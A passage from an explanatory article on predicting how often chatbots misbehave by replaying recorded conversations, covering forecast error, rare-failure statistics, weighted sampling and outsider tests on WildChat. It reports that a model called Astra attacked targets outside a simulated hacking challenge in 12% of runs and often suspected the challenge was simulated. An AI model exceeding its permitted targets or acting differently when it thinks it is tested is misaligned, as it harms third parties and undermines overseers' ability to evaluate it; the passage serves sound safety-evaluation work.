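which gives p = 9%.

Williams and colleagues' error analysis partly answers this. A habit like this would produce different rates in replays of GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's, and for the behaviors they tracked, the two rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Using more recent conversations might reduce this error further, since rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. But the models in the study were closely related, and the researchers warn that their results do not show that the method would still work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

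A recorded user also cannot react to the new reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The forecasts estimate the rate of bad replies, so even an accurate one would not measure harm that builds up over a conversation, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

OpenAI covers part of this gap with closed-loop tests, in which a simulated user holds long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and a grader checks every reply. But OpenAI made these conversations difficult on purpose, so their failure rates do not predict how often real conversations go wrong.

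### Rare failures

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a replay of one million conversations, this gives:

| Frequency of the failure | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |

OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations would happen about 50 times a week.

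An audit needs more than one example of an unknown behavior to find it. When Williams and colleagues checked real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment, they claimed only that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, their sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 examples. They assumed, without testing it, that the audit would catch any behavior with at least 10.

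Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehavior is likely, then giving each of them less weight in the results. If risky conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each should get a weight of 1/50. This works only if developers know which conversations are risky, and it cannot help when a new ability leads to failures that older conversations would never elicit. They therefore recommend using replay in addition to adversarial tests rather than in place of them.

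The two kinds of test gave very different results for Astra. It seriously misbehaved in 0.063% of runs that replayed employees' ordinary coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Both rates may be accurate, because employees' coding tasks rarely resemble such a challenge. But Astra often considered that the challenge might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

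### Testing by outsiders

Only developers have access to recent conversations with their models. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

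Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either, which the grader uses to detect behaviors such as deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviors on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

An outside group could use this method to compare models from different companies, but it would still need the companies' data to check its forecasts. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, since all of its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models. Because WildChat consists of chats, the result does not show whether public data could predict how agents behave.
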